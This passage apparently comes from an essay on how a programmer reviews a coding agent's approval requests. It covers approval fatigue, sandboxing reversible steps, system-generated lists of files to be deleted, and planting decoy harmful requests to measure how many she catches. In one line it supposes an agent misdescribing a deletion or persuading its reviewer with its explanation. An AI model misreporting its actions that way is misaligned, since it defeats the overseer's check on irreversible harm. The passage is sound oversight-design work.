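Suppose a coding agent asks a programmer for approval 2,000 times a month. Of these requests, 1,900 are for steps that are easy to undo, such as editing a file in its project. The other 100 are for steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or sending it elsewhere, and four of those would do serious harm.

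She now spends five seconds on each request, or about 2.8 hours a month. At that speed, and with approval fatigue, she might notice one harmful request in ten, so on average 3.6 of the 4 would get through. Adding a warning or a 30-second wait to every request would be a mistake, because the wait alone would take more than 16 hours a month, nearly all of it on harmless steps.

A better choice is to let the agent do the 1,900 reversible steps without asking, in a copy of the project with no access to the network or to customers' data. She reviews the result before it leaves the copy. She can then spend 90 seconds on each of the other 100 requests, which takes 2.5 hours, plus the time to review the finished work. If she notices half of the harmful requests at that pace, she approves two.

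The information she sees in those 90 seconds also matters. The agent's explanation for deleting files is like the highlighted words in a beer review, and may persuade her whether or not the deletion is safe. A list of the files that would be deleted, and whether they are backed up, is more like the path through the maze. The operating system should produce this list, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also misdescribe what it is about to do. If the list raises the share of harmful requests she catches to three in four, only one gets through.

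The agent should not state its confidence until someone has checked such statements against its record. It may be worth asking once, at the start of a task, what the plan assumes, since this takes little time. Asking users to write each command before seeing the agent's would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but they could write a few each week if they want to keep the skill.

Her rates of one in ten, a half and three in four are guesses, so she or her employer should measure them. Over a few months, a colleague could plant 20 harmful requests, set up so that approving them does no damage, and count how many she catches and how many good requests she refuses. If she catches 15, her true rate is probably between about 50% and 90%. If she catches only three, the agent should no longer be allowed to delete or send data, because her approval gives little protection.
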